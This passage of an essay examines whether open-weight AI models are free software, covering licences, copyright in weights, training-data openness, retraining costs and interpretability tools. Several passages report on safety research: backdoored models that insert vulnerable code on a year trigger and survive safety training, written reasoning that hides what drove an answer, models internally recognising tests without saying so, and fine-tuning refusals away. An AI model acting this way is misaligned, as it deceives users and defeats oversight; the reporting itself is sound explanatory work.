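McDuff and colleagues defended RAIL licences in 2024, arguing that without one a researcher has to release a model for every purpose or keep it private. They thought legislation was too slow to replace such licences and too general to reflect the weaknesses of a particular model. For example, a translation model that makes many mistakes may be harmless for leisure but dangerous for medical documents, and its developer knows this before legislators do. They also argued that restrictions deter misuse even if nobody sues, because companies employ lawyers to check compliance.

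Mitchell agreed that a credible legal threat can work "surprisingly well", but only against people who read the terms and can be found and held to account. An insurance company fits that description much better than an anonymous fraudster does.

In a statement of April 2026, quoted by Slashdot, the Free Software Foundation called these licences nonfree and unethical. They are nonfree by definition because they restrict use, and freedom 0 is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The Foundation argued that they are unethical because use restrictions do not stop a developer from exercising power over users, and because denying people a program also prevents them from using it for the common good. It preferred public and community support for freedom-respecting tools, strong copyleft, and organisations with enough money to enforce copyleft. Singhal (2024) had already described a "rising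 tide" of nonfree licences in AI in *Codes Bound by Ethics*, a talk for the separate Free Software Foundation Europe.

Several Slashdot readers objected that the Foundation's own General Public License also restricts people. It does restrict how people distribute a program, but it lets them run the program as they like. Another reader made the better objection that governments have data and weapons that ordinary people lack, so an equal right to use a powerful model may help governments more than ordinary people. The Foundation's argument depends on the assumption that more free software gives people more real choices, which is less certain when the software can help one group watch another.

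The wider case against unrestricted release is more about misuse than licences. Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with fraud, computer attacks or weapons, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. A server's operator can watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do that for a model on a stranger's computer. Freedom 1 is part of the problem, because people can use the same technique to remove silly refusals and necessary ones. The danger grows as open-weight models become more capable.

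Defenders of open release reply that what matters is how much risk a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and older open weights. They also point out that people who protect computer systems need capable models, and that outsiders can test a model for dangers more thoroughly if they have its weights. The argument about added risk was easier to make when open-weight models were weak. We can learn little from the models of 2023 about the risk that an open-weight model might add if it nearly matches the best closed ones.

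Some developers try to reduce the danger before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the weights. Users cannot get around this by ignoring the licence, although someone with enough data and computing power might train the missing skills back in. The cut also limits honest users, such as someone who wants the model to look for weaknesses in her own home network.

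A licence will not stop someone planning a serious crime. Use restrictions probably have the most effect on established organisations with lawful but disputed aims, such as a company that sells software to predict crime, and they may do some good there. They also burden ordinary users, who have to accept a list of forbidden purposes that somebody else wrote.

### Does anyone own the weights?

All of these licences depend on the developer having a right to license. For source code, that right is copyright, which the programmer gets automatically by writing the code. It is less certain that copyright covers weights, and the question remains unsettled. United States law requires a human author, and in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not earn copyright. Nobody chooses the individual weights, because the training process calculates them. Developers can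 argue that people chose the data, the architecture and the settings, but a court might see those as choices about a method and not about the resulting numbers.

Whom a licence binds depends on whether copyright covers the model's weights. If it does, anyone who copies them needs permission and must accept the terms attached to it. If it does not, the licence can work only as a contract between people who agreed to it. RAIL licences generally rely on both copyright and contract, as McDuff and colleagues explained in 2024. Google's older Gemma terms also rely on both, and state that people accept them "by using" Gemma, wherever they got it. But a court might well refuse to enforce a contract against someone who received the file from a friend and never saw the terms.

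This uncertainty poses little risk to a user of Gemma 4, because at worst the Apache License gives her permission she did not need. Without copyright in weights, restrictive licences would lose much of their force, and so would copyleft, which depends on copyright. A company could then take a copylefted model, improve it and keep the improved version secret.

Even if copyright covers a model's weights, copyleft might not cover many of the models derived from them. People often publish a fine-tuned model as a small file of adjustments, which the user combines with the original weights. A court would have to decide whether that file counts as a changed version of the original. If someone trains a new model on an old model's answers, the new one may contain none of the old weights, so copyleft would probably not apply. Google's contract is meant to cover this case, but it binds only people who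 have accepted it.

The Free Software Foundation has also tried to apply copyleft through the texts that developers train on. According to the Open Access Tracking Project's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026), the Foundation urged Anthropic and other developers to release their trained models, training settings and source code to users under a free licence. It added that it usually avoids lawsuits, but if a court case showed a violation of its copyright, it would demand freedom for users as part of any settlement.

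That demand has legal force only if developers infringe copyright by training or distributing a model. Two European courts reached different conclusions about distribution in November 2025. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The laws and the facts differed, so the judgments are compatible, but they give the Foundation only modest support.

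If a developer had no right under copyright to use some of its training data, its licence cannot fix that for the people who download the model. Moonshot's and Google's terms, like the MIT and Apache licences, disclaim any warranty that the model does not infringe others' rights.

### What public law adds

Legislation applies to people whether or not they have accepted a licence. The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives developers a reason to choose freer terms. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act exempts them from this requirement if they publish the weights, with information about the architecture and how to use the model, under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and distribute it. They must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a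 summary of the training content.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence permits only research or non-commercial use, or limits the number of users. Llama 4 would not qualify, and K3 probably would not either, because of its revenue threshold. The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The largest open-weight models may well exceed that figure, in which case a freer licence would not exempt their developers from the paperwork.

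In California, the dispute was about whether the law could force developers to take permissions back. The state's AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI systems to put a hidden label in the images, video and audio that the systems produce, but not in text. Under the older version, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a provider who knew that a licensee had removed a system's ability to add the label had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. Early drafts of SB 1000, a 2026 bill to amend the Act, kept this duty but changed "revoke" to "terminate" and cut the time to 72 hours.

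GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's open source code, opposed the clause together with Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. GitHub argued that open source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and that developers can safely build on each other's work only because nobody can withdraw permission later. The coalition saw no need to involve the licence, because the law already applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a system.

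Bradley Kühn (2026), of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, called this argument "sophistry". He wrote that permissive licences such as MIT allow a distributor to add further terms, including one that satisfies California. The General Public License already ends for anyone who violates it, and it requires people who cannot obey both the licence and another legal duty to stop distributing the program. He also wrote that none of the AI systems in wide use is free software, and that GitHub had not named one that the law would keep from being distributed.

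An MIT licence can sit beside other terms, as Kühn rightly says, but if one of those terms lets the developer end the licence because a user has made a particular change, the user no longer has the whole of freedom 1. His claim that no free systems exist depends on what counts as free. Black Forest Labs had published the weights of an image model under Apache 2.0 in 2024, which is a counterexample only if weights without training data are enough. The Build, a technology blog, agreed with Kühn about how the licences work and thought the clause would have little effect on people who publish weights for strangers to download. But it objected that, under the draft, a termination was meant to stop a whole chain of people from sharing copies, an outcome free licences exist to prevent.

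The legislature changed the clause before it passed the bill, which CalMatters (2026) records as law from 30 September 2026. A provider who learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the label can still terminate the licence within 72 hours, but can now send a notice instead. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore the label or stop using and sharing the system, and must report which it has done. If the licensee does neither, or does not report, the provider informs the state's Attorney General. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as replacing the old revocation rule. GitHub's coalition therefore won its main point, because a developer who chose Apache 2.0 can obey the law without revoking the licence. However, the licensee still cannot keep using a version without the label, even if the licence permits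 it.

SB 1000 also removed a threshold that had limited the Act to systems with more than a million monthly users. A volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned image model now has a provider's duties if somebody in California can download it, as The Build pointed out before the bill passed. The duty to label applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and nobody yet knows what that means for a model whose users can remove the labelling step. From 1 January 2027, a separate rule is due to forbid websites from knowingly offering systems that do not label their output. The Build expected sites to filter uploads or block some regions rather than assess every model. People who cannot program seldom alter image models themselves, so the law would affect them mainly by leading volunteers to stop publishing modified versions and websites to stop hosting them.

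## Is a model free if its training data is withheld?

To change ordinary software, people need its source code as well as a licence that permits changes. Stallman's definition makes access to the source code a condition of freedoms 1 and 3. DeepSeek's R1 model has an MIT licence, which permits any change. Its users have the weights, the architecture and code for running the model, but not the training text. They have what they need if the weights count as the source code. If the training text is the source code, they are in much the same position as the MIT laboratory would have been if Xerox had permitted changes but withheld the source.

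The Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative give different answers, but R1 fails both organisations' tests. They disagree about a much smaller group of models, whose developers describe all the training data but cannot or will not share some of it.

### Which part is the source code?

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, says that "the training data is the source code for the AI model" and must meet the same definition as any other source code. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes him along with security expert Bruce Schneier, who called the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI "terrible" because it allows secret training data. In their view, training works like compiling, so people who receive only the weights can use and share them but cannot learn why the model behaves as it does. A contributor to *The Missing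 Third Leg*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum, brought up freeware, an old name for programs that people could run and share but not study or modify.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* makes the opposite case by contrasting language models with the Linux kernel. People wrote the kernel, other people can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the same executable from it. A language model acquires its behaviour during training, often in ways its developers cannot predict or explain, and even they have trouble repeating a training run. A contributor to *Training data access*, another discussion on the forum, denied that a trained model is even analogous to an executable, because its operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the data. But an executable's operations are exactly defined too, and the laboratory's programmers still could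 not add their jam message to Xerox's program.

The Initiative has a better argument, based on how people modify models in practice. A company that wants a model to write like its own help desk fine-tunes the existing weights on some examples. It would do the same even if it had all the original data, because training from scratch would cost far more and might not give a better result. Programmers who have the source code, however, rarely choose to edit the executable, so the comparison with compiling fails on this point.

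But people want to make other changes too, and the form they would prefer to work from depends on the change:

| Change | What people would start from | What they lack if the data is secret |
|---|---|---|
| A different tone, or fewer refusals | The weights and some new examples | Very little |
| Better command of a small language | The weights and a large amount of new text | A record of what the model has already read, and old text to mix in so that it keeps its other skills |
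| Removal of one book or one person's details | The weights for an approximate result; the data and training code for a certain one | The certain method |
| Removal of a hidden bias or back door | The weights, if further training works; otherwise the data and training code | A way to look for the cause and to train again without it |
| A new model with a different architecture | The data and training code | Most of the starting material |

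Back doors are the clearest example of why the data can matter. A back door is a planted behaviour that appears only when the user's text contains a certain trigger, and an attacker may need to control only a small part of the training data to create one. Further training may not remove it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024, and this behaviour survived standard safety training.

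In February 2025, speakers from the Free Software Foundation made a similar claim about bias at FOSDEM, a free software conference in Brussels. They said that more training cannot remove a bias, so users need to be able to retrain the model from scratch. Later in the talk, they listed this among their unanswered questions. Fine-tuning does change some biases, so the claim is too strong. The experiment at Anthropic supports a narrower claim, that someone with only the weights may be unable to tell whether an unwanted behaviour is gone. Having the data would help, although one poisoned page among billions is also hard to find.

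Withholding data also gives the developer an advantage over everyone else, by the Initiative's own measure. The Initiative says that access to the preferred form should give everyone the same ability to fork a system as its original developers. One participant in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, also on the Initiative's forum, objected that for many models most of the work lies in collecting and selecting the data. Outsiders who cannot see the data cannot contribute to that work, and they have to collect their own data to train the next model, while the developer can reuse the original data.

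Training code sometimes matters more than training data. A program can learn poker by playing thousands of rounds against itself. The training data is the record of those rounds, and the developer may throw it away because the training code can produce more. In that case the code is much closer than the data to being the source.

Kooyman and Siewicz, in *Free Software Foundation’s criteria for free machine learning applications*, the slides for the FOSDEM talk, accept that the parts of a model that are not software have no equivalent of source code. They ask what users need to control their computing, and include the training data in the answer. This is better than arguing over the analogy with source code, because it allows that users may need several parts for different reasons.

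### The Open Source Initiative's answer

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the weights, the complete code to train and run the system, and what the definition calls "data information", which must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

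The developer must provide data information in three parts. The first describes all the training data, including any that cannot be shared, and covers where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The second lists the publicly available data and where to find it. The third does the same for data that other organisations supply, including data they charge for.

In its FAQ, the Initiative sorts training data into four classes. People may copy, change and pass on open data, and the developer must share it. Anyone can inspect public data while it stays online. Obtainable data may cost money. Unshareable data includes private information such as medical records. For unshareable data, the Initiative wants a description detailed enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

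The answers are a little stricter than the definition, which requires a list of the publicly available data but does not clearly require the developer to supply a copy of it. The difference matters because web pages disappear. The Initiative acknowledges this problem and hopes that communities will develop standards and tools to address it.

In the hospital example, this rule would help a second hospital, which could follow the description and build a similar model. A patients' group could read the description but couldn't repeat the work, because it would have no records. Most users who wanted to fork such a model would depend on another institution that holds the same kind of data.

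*We Love Open Source*, a publication of All Things Open, defends data information as the same approach Stallman took in the GNU General Public License, which defines source code as the preferred form for making changes. But that licence requires anyone who distributes an executable to provide the source code itself or a reliable way to get it, so even a thorough description of the code would not be enough.

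The Initiative says that volunteers who analysed several systems found training code more important than training data for making changes. Critics disputed how it counted the volunteers' votes. *Free Software Supporter* (2024), the Free Software Foundation's monthly newsletter, calls the definition's failure to require reproducibility for language models an "especially fatal oversight" in its summary of a critical article by Bradley M. Kuhn. The summary adds that the Initiative saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet.

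Even this definition excludes most of the well-known open-weight models. In the Initiative's trials, Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had unacceptable licences, or both. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM and two others would probably have passed with different licences. The Initiative says these results are not certificates, and it does not plan to review individual systems. The words "open source" on a model's download page therefore do not mean that the Initiative has checked it.

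### The Free Software Foundation's answer

The Free Software Foundation set out its first conclusions in October 2024, the same month as the Initiative's definition. It would call a machine learning application free only if the software was free and "all its training data and the related scripts" respected users according to the four freedoms, so a complete description of the data would not be enough.

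The Foundation also considered developers with good moral reasons to keep data such as medical records private. An application trained on such records would still be nonfree, but using it might be "ethically excusable" if it helped with a specialised job that is vital for society, such as diagnosing a disease. Under the conditions quoted by FOSS Force, the software in the application must be free, and users must receive the application in a form that lets them train it further, retrain it differently from scratch, or both.

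So a doctor might be justified in using an open-weight model for diagnosis without its training data, provided that the hospital could fine-tune it and all the software was free. The same model on a company's server would not qualify, because the hospital would not have a copy. An ordinary chatbot would not qualify either, because it does no specialised job of this kind. On the Initiative's forum, someone replying from the Initiative's side took the exception as a sign that the two organisations were close. The exception does show that the Foundation values fine-tuning, but it concerns when people may use a nonfree system, whereas the Initiative would call some systems with private data "open source".

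By the FOSDEM talk four months later, the Foundation was presenting the exception as an open question. An audience member asked about software that detects images of child sexual abuse. Its developers need such images for training, and publishing them would cause terrible harm. The speakers replied that a nonfree system might be morally justifiable in such cases, but they were still considering the question. They did not want to call such a system "almost free", because they feared intermediate labels would weaken the standard. They also hoped a strict standard would encourage people to find ways to build useful systems without private data.

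The speakers said the final criteria were "not going to take us years", but set no deadline. Nearly two years later, the Foundation does not seem to have published them. The contents list of the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) for 1 December does not mention them. But the Foundation has used its provisional answer in public arguments, including its April 2026 statement against Responsible AI licences.

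A month earlier, the Free Software Foundation had also asked Anthropic for its complete training inputs, along with the model, settings and source code. According to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the Foundation had learned that Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Stallman. The Foundation holds a copyright in the book and publishes it under a free licence for documents.

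The lawsuit behind the appeal, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, shows how hard this would be. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* explains that the court ruled training on the books was fair use, but left for trial whether Anthropic could lawfully download them from pirate libraries. The parties settled for $1.5 billion. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy its copies of the pirated files but does not require it to release a model. To publish its complete training inputs, Anthropic would have needed permission from many other authors.

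### The Conservancy and Debian

The Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) describes an ideal system and leaves definitions to others. It comes from a committee the Conservancy set up after Microsoft announced GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Its slogan is "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout". The ideal system's developers would publish its weights, settings and code under free licences. They would also identify all the training data, which anyone could download under a free licence. When the system repeated part of its training data, it would notify the user and add the right licence notice.

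The committee also wanted people to use the system only for writing free software. That hope is harmless, but a licence that required it would violate freedom 0. The committee avoided the problem by saying its statement was neither "prescriptive nor definitional". It also wrote that the public could not reproduce any system then available, although the Initiative's volunteers had just approved OLMo and Pythia. The two claims may be compatible, because the committee was discussing programming assistants specifically and the volunteers were not. The Software Freedom Conservancy gathered a new committee in November 2025, after concluding that free software projects could no longer rely on banning language models outright.

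Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, had to decide which models it could distribute. *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), a message to one of its mailing lists, explains that Debian applies its freedom rules to everything it distributes, while many similar projects apply such rules only to code that runs. Its example is Alien Arena, a game whose engine is free but whose artwork does not meet Debian's guidelines. Debian keeps the game out of its main collection, while other projects see no problem. The message was a reply to Stefano Zacchiroli, who considered data that is not open "less nasty" than nonfree code.

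In 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed that Debian should not treat a model as free, whatever its licence, if it came without its original training data and training program. Debian could then not include such a model in its main collection. An earlier, unofficial policy had called these models "toxic candy". According to an appendix that Debian published with the proposal, some of them might meet the Initiative's definition and still fail this test.

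Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, before the developers voted. The discussion had shown that the question affected more than chatbots. Small trained models do jobs such as recognising printed text or removing noise from recordings, and a strict rule could exclude programs that people had used for years. Debian keeps programs that are free but depend on something nonfree in a separate section called "contrib", and FOSS Force suggested that free software projects might treat AI the same way. It called this an "unsatisfactory compromise", but the arrangement would at least let users know what is missing.

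### How Stallman's answer developed

In a message from August 2023, before any of these statements, Stallman asked only for a free licence on the weights. He said the models he had heard of were either secret, so that people could use them only on a server, or released under licences that restricted freedom 0. He did not mention training data, so his message alone would have allowed a model such as R1, which has an MIT licence, to count as free.

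Three years later, in August 2026, Stallman included the data. He told Hall in *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman* that since January he had heard of one language model "which seems to be released with freedom, including the training inputs". He did not name the model, but said "we would describe it as 'free'" if that proved true. His condition could be demanding, because somebody would have to check that the data was available and that its terms allowed people to copy and change it.

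A person who used this model through a company's website would still lack software freedom by his standard, no matter how much data its developers had published, because that is service as a software substitute (SaaSS).

### Models that come with their data

Olmo 3 and Apertus show what a fully open release can provide. The Allen Institute for AI published Olmo 3 in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The weights and code are under the Apache 2.0 licence. The institute also published the training data, the code that prepared it, and copies of the model from different stages of training. Other developers can start from one of these copies instead of using the finished weights or training from scratch.

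The institute released Olmo 3's training data under a licence that requires users to give credit. The licence can cover only the collection as a whole, and copyright in the individual web pages may belong to people who never gave permission. Olmo 3 gives outsiders far more to study than an ordinary open-weight model does, but it may not meet the Foundation's demand that the data itself respect the four freedoms.

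Two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, also under Apache 2.0. The larger version has 70 billion weights. The developers used publicly available data and left out pages from websites that had opted out of crawling by AI companies, even pages copied before the website opted out. They published the training code and the scripts for preparing the data, so outsiders can rebuild the dataset as long as its sources remain available.

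Some developers have tried to meet the stricter standard. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under open licences. They used it to train two models of seven billion weights each, which performed about as well as older models trained on ordinary web text with a similar amount of computing. So developers can train a language model on openly licensed data, although models of this size are far behind the best open-weight models of 2026.

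Retraining a large model costs far more than most people could pay. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed is 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Each weight is used in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training code calculates how to adjust the weight.

The main training run of the larger Olmo 3 model used about 5.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training its 32 billion parameters took about 10²⁴ operations. If a specialised chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run would take about 730,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.5 million. Under the same assumptions, training the larger Apertus model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $9 million. Failed attempts, staff and later stages of training would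 add to both figures.

Because the cost depends on N multiplied by D, smaller models cost much less to train. By the same calculation, a model with one billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training data would cost about $830. It would be much less capable, but it might do a narrow job well. This supports the point made by the Foundation's speakers at FOSDEM that people should not judge the demand for training data by the largest language models alone. A club could afford to retrain a small model, but it would need a member who knew how.

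A new training run would not produce exactly the same weights. Thousands of chips may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which causes tiny differences that grow during training. Programmers can sometimes show that a rebuilt executable is identical to the published one. With a large model, they can usually show only that a new run gives similar results, so they could miss a small hidden change.

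### Can developers refuse for good reasons?

Developers have strong reasons to withhold private data. Patients who let a hospital use their records for research have not agreed to let strangers download them. The Initiative also points out that communities protect much Indigenous knowledge through arrangements that do not fit open licences. Neither organisation wants developers to publish such material. The Foundation would call a model trained on this withheld data nonfree, but the Initiative would still call it open source if the developer described the data well enough.

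Withholding the data does not make it safe to publish the weights. Models memorise some of their training text, and people can sometimes extract it with the right questions. The developers of Apertus tried to address this with a filter that they update when people ask them to delete personal details. They advise anyone who runs the model to download the latest filter every six months, but someone who set up the model at home without technical help may easily forget. Developers who worry about privacy should therefore ask whether private records belong in a public model at all, even if they withhold the dataset.

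Copyright can also keep developers from sharing training data, because some countries let them copy protected works for training without asking every owner but do not let them pass the copies on. If free models could be trained only on data that everyone may share, their developers would have less data than companies that make closed models, which can use everything the law allows. The Initiative says this would confine open source AI to a tiny "niche". It also notes that countries define the public domain differently, so a developer may be confident that it can legally use a text but unable to promise that a user abroad can.

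This is a good reason to think that a strict rule would make free models weaker, but it does not show that users have the same control without the data. The Foundation's speakers compared the problem with what their movement calls the "Java trap". Developers had written free programs in Java, but users needed nonfree software to run them until programmers wrote a free replacement. The speakers suggested that a model whose data the law keeps private might be free but trapped in the same way. They thought that some systems would not be free for now, and that people could work on freely licensed data in the meantime. However, replacing Java was a single large project, while freeing the contents of the web would require millions of copyright owners to agree or the law to change.

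The Initiative's rule is more useful to someone who needs a capable model this year, but the Foundation's makes it clearer what that person still lacks. Privacy and copyright do not excuse a developer who publishes nothing about the training data, because a developer can respect both while describing its sources and filters, as the Initiative requires. Most developers of open-weight models do not publish even that description.

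### What published data gives someone who will never retrain a model

Olmo 3's training text runs to roughly four trillion words, which would take one person about 30,000 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. Ordinary users therefore have to rely on search tools and other people's investigations, much as they rely on programmers to read source code.

Suppose a speaker of Romansh, a language with a few tens of thousands of speakers in Switzerland, finds that a model mixes up the language's regional varieties. If the developer has published the training data, a linguist can search it and may discover that most of the Romansh text came from one valley or from poor machine translations. A local group can then collect better text and pay someone to fine-tune the model's weights. If the data is withheld, the linguist can still test the model and the group can still pay for fine-tuning, but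 they have to guess what caused the problem and what text to collect.

Published data also helps people choose between models. Developers advertise scores on standard tests, and a model may score well because the questions and answers were in its training data. Researchers can check this with the data. With a simple search page, a writer who doesn't program can find out whether a model's developer used her books. Some tools also link a model's answers to passages in its training data.

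Releasing the training data also protects users against the developer. If the Allen Institute stopped work on Olmo or took it in a direction that users disliked, a university or a public body could train a successor from the same material. Doing so would cost millions of dollars, so the threat is less credible than the threat to fork a small program, which one volunteer might maintain. It still gives users some of the protection that Pettit's account of freedom calls for, because the developer is not the only organisation that can continue the work. With an ordinary open-weight model, outsiders can keep using and fine-tuning the last version, but they would need to assemble new data to train a replacement.

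A person who only wants a model with a different tone or fewer refusals gains little from published training data. She may reasonably prefer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far more capable than Olmo 3 or Apertus, even though Moonshot has not published the model's training data. Someone who relies on a model for election news or medical advice has more reason to want outsiders to be able to examine its training data, and may accept a weaker model for that.

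## What can a non-programmer learn about a model and change in it?

Freedom 1 covers both studying a program and changing it. Programmers usually study ordinary software in order to change it, reading the source code to find the line they need to edit. People can change a model without finding such a line, by writing instructions or supplying examples, and someone who cannot program may be as good at this as a programmer.

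Suppose a museum guide in Chania, Crete, who cannot program wants a model to answer visitors in Cretan Greek. She has chosen an open-weight model with eight billion weights. Before she changes it, she wants to know what it can already do and why it makes mistakes.

### Why experts cannot read the weights either

A programmer with the Xerox printer's source code could have searched it for the word "jam" to find the fault. Weights are numbers, with no names or comments to search for. When the guide asks her model a question, almost every weight is used to calculate each token of the answer. No single weight holds the Cretan word for "where", and the weights that help to produce it also help to produce thousands of unrelated words. The intermediate results of the calculation, which researchers call activations, are also long lists of numbers.

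Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what these calculations do. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 Anthropic paper that compared this work to turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Xerox had a readable version of its printer's program, but no readable version of a language model has ever existed, even at the company that trained it.

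Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates more on safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress. Anthropic runs monitors based on them, but the team does not yet trust them as its main protection. Google DeepMind had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how its researchers gave up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for narrower problems.

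Some researchers are more hopeful. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported in 2026 that neurons, the small units inside a model that respond to its input, are easier to interpret than most people had assumed. According to testingthewaters, when Goodfire switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model, the prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

Researchers can also mistake meaningless explanations for real ones. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a brain scanner seemed to detect a dead salmon's reactions to photographs of people. If specialists can miss this, the guide has little chance of spotting it in a convincing diagram.

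### Documentation and questions

The guide can start with the model card, the page where a developer describes a model's purpose, languages and test results. The card for Meta's Llama 3.1 lists eight supported languages, and Greek is not one of them. From this she can learn that Meta does not promise good Greek, but not how bad the model's Cretan will be.

She can find that out by asking the model the same question in standard Greek and in Cretan. If she changes nothing else, any consistent difference in the answers probably comes from the dialect. She needs to repeat each question, because the program normally picks tokens partly at random. This testing takes patience and knowledge of the subject, and she has both. Downloaded weights help a little because they stay the same between tests, while a company can change the model behind its website at any time.

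She might also ask the model why it gave an answer. But the explanation is also predicted text, and it may not match the calculation that produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. That year, Anthropic researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one.

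Researchers have found similar gaps using tools that read activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation's numbers from that description. A better description makes the rebuilt numbers closer to the originals. When they used this method on Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the activations indicated that the model was being tested, although its answers never mentioned it.

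Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Those are closed models, but the result for R1 gives no reason to expect the written reasoning of open-weight models to be more informative. If the guide's model explains that an odd word is old Cretan, she should look it up.

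### Tracing an answer to its training text

If the developer has published the training data, the guide can look for the source of a phrase herself. OLMoTrace, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, marks the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training text. She asks one of the institute's Olmo models a question on a web page, then clicks on the highlighted phrases in its reply.

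*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur in the training data. It keeps those made of the least common words, since a match on a phrase like "in the middle of the" is not very informative. It then fetches up to ten documents for each passage and puts the most relevant ones first. The training data for the largest model covered contained 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, too much to read through for every question. The developers therefore built an index that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. A search can discard half of the remaining index at each step, so it needs only about 42 steps to find a phrase. The tool took 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

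In one of their examples, the model answered that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace showed web pages with the same words. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives another example, an answer about the singer Celine Dion in which some phrases, including her date of birth, match the training text. Such a match shows where the model could have picked up a claim, but the web page may be wrong. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer. The same fact may appear on thousands of other pages in different words.

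The tool finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name breaks the match. Cretan has no official spelling, so the guide could miss matches in dialect text for the same reason.

Nobody outside the company can build such a tool for a model whose training data is secret, such as R1 or Moonshot's Kimi models. Even for Olmo, the guide depends on the institute to run the index, which is stored on 40 terabytes of fast disks.

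### Looking inside a model from a web browser

Most interpretability tools require programming, but some researchers have tried to make them usable by people who don't program. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a web page with two techniques for open-weight models. Logit lens shows which token the model would produce if its calculation stopped at an earlier layer. Activation patching copies an activation from one sentence into another to see whether the answer changes. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If the user drags an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower onto this one, the model produces "Paris", which suggests that the activation carried the tower's location.

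Before building the page, the researchers held a workshop on logit lens for 13 philosophy graduate students. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One gave a model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw that several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, though the final layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The middle layers seem to reflect a stereotype that does not appear in the final answer. But the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model in general.

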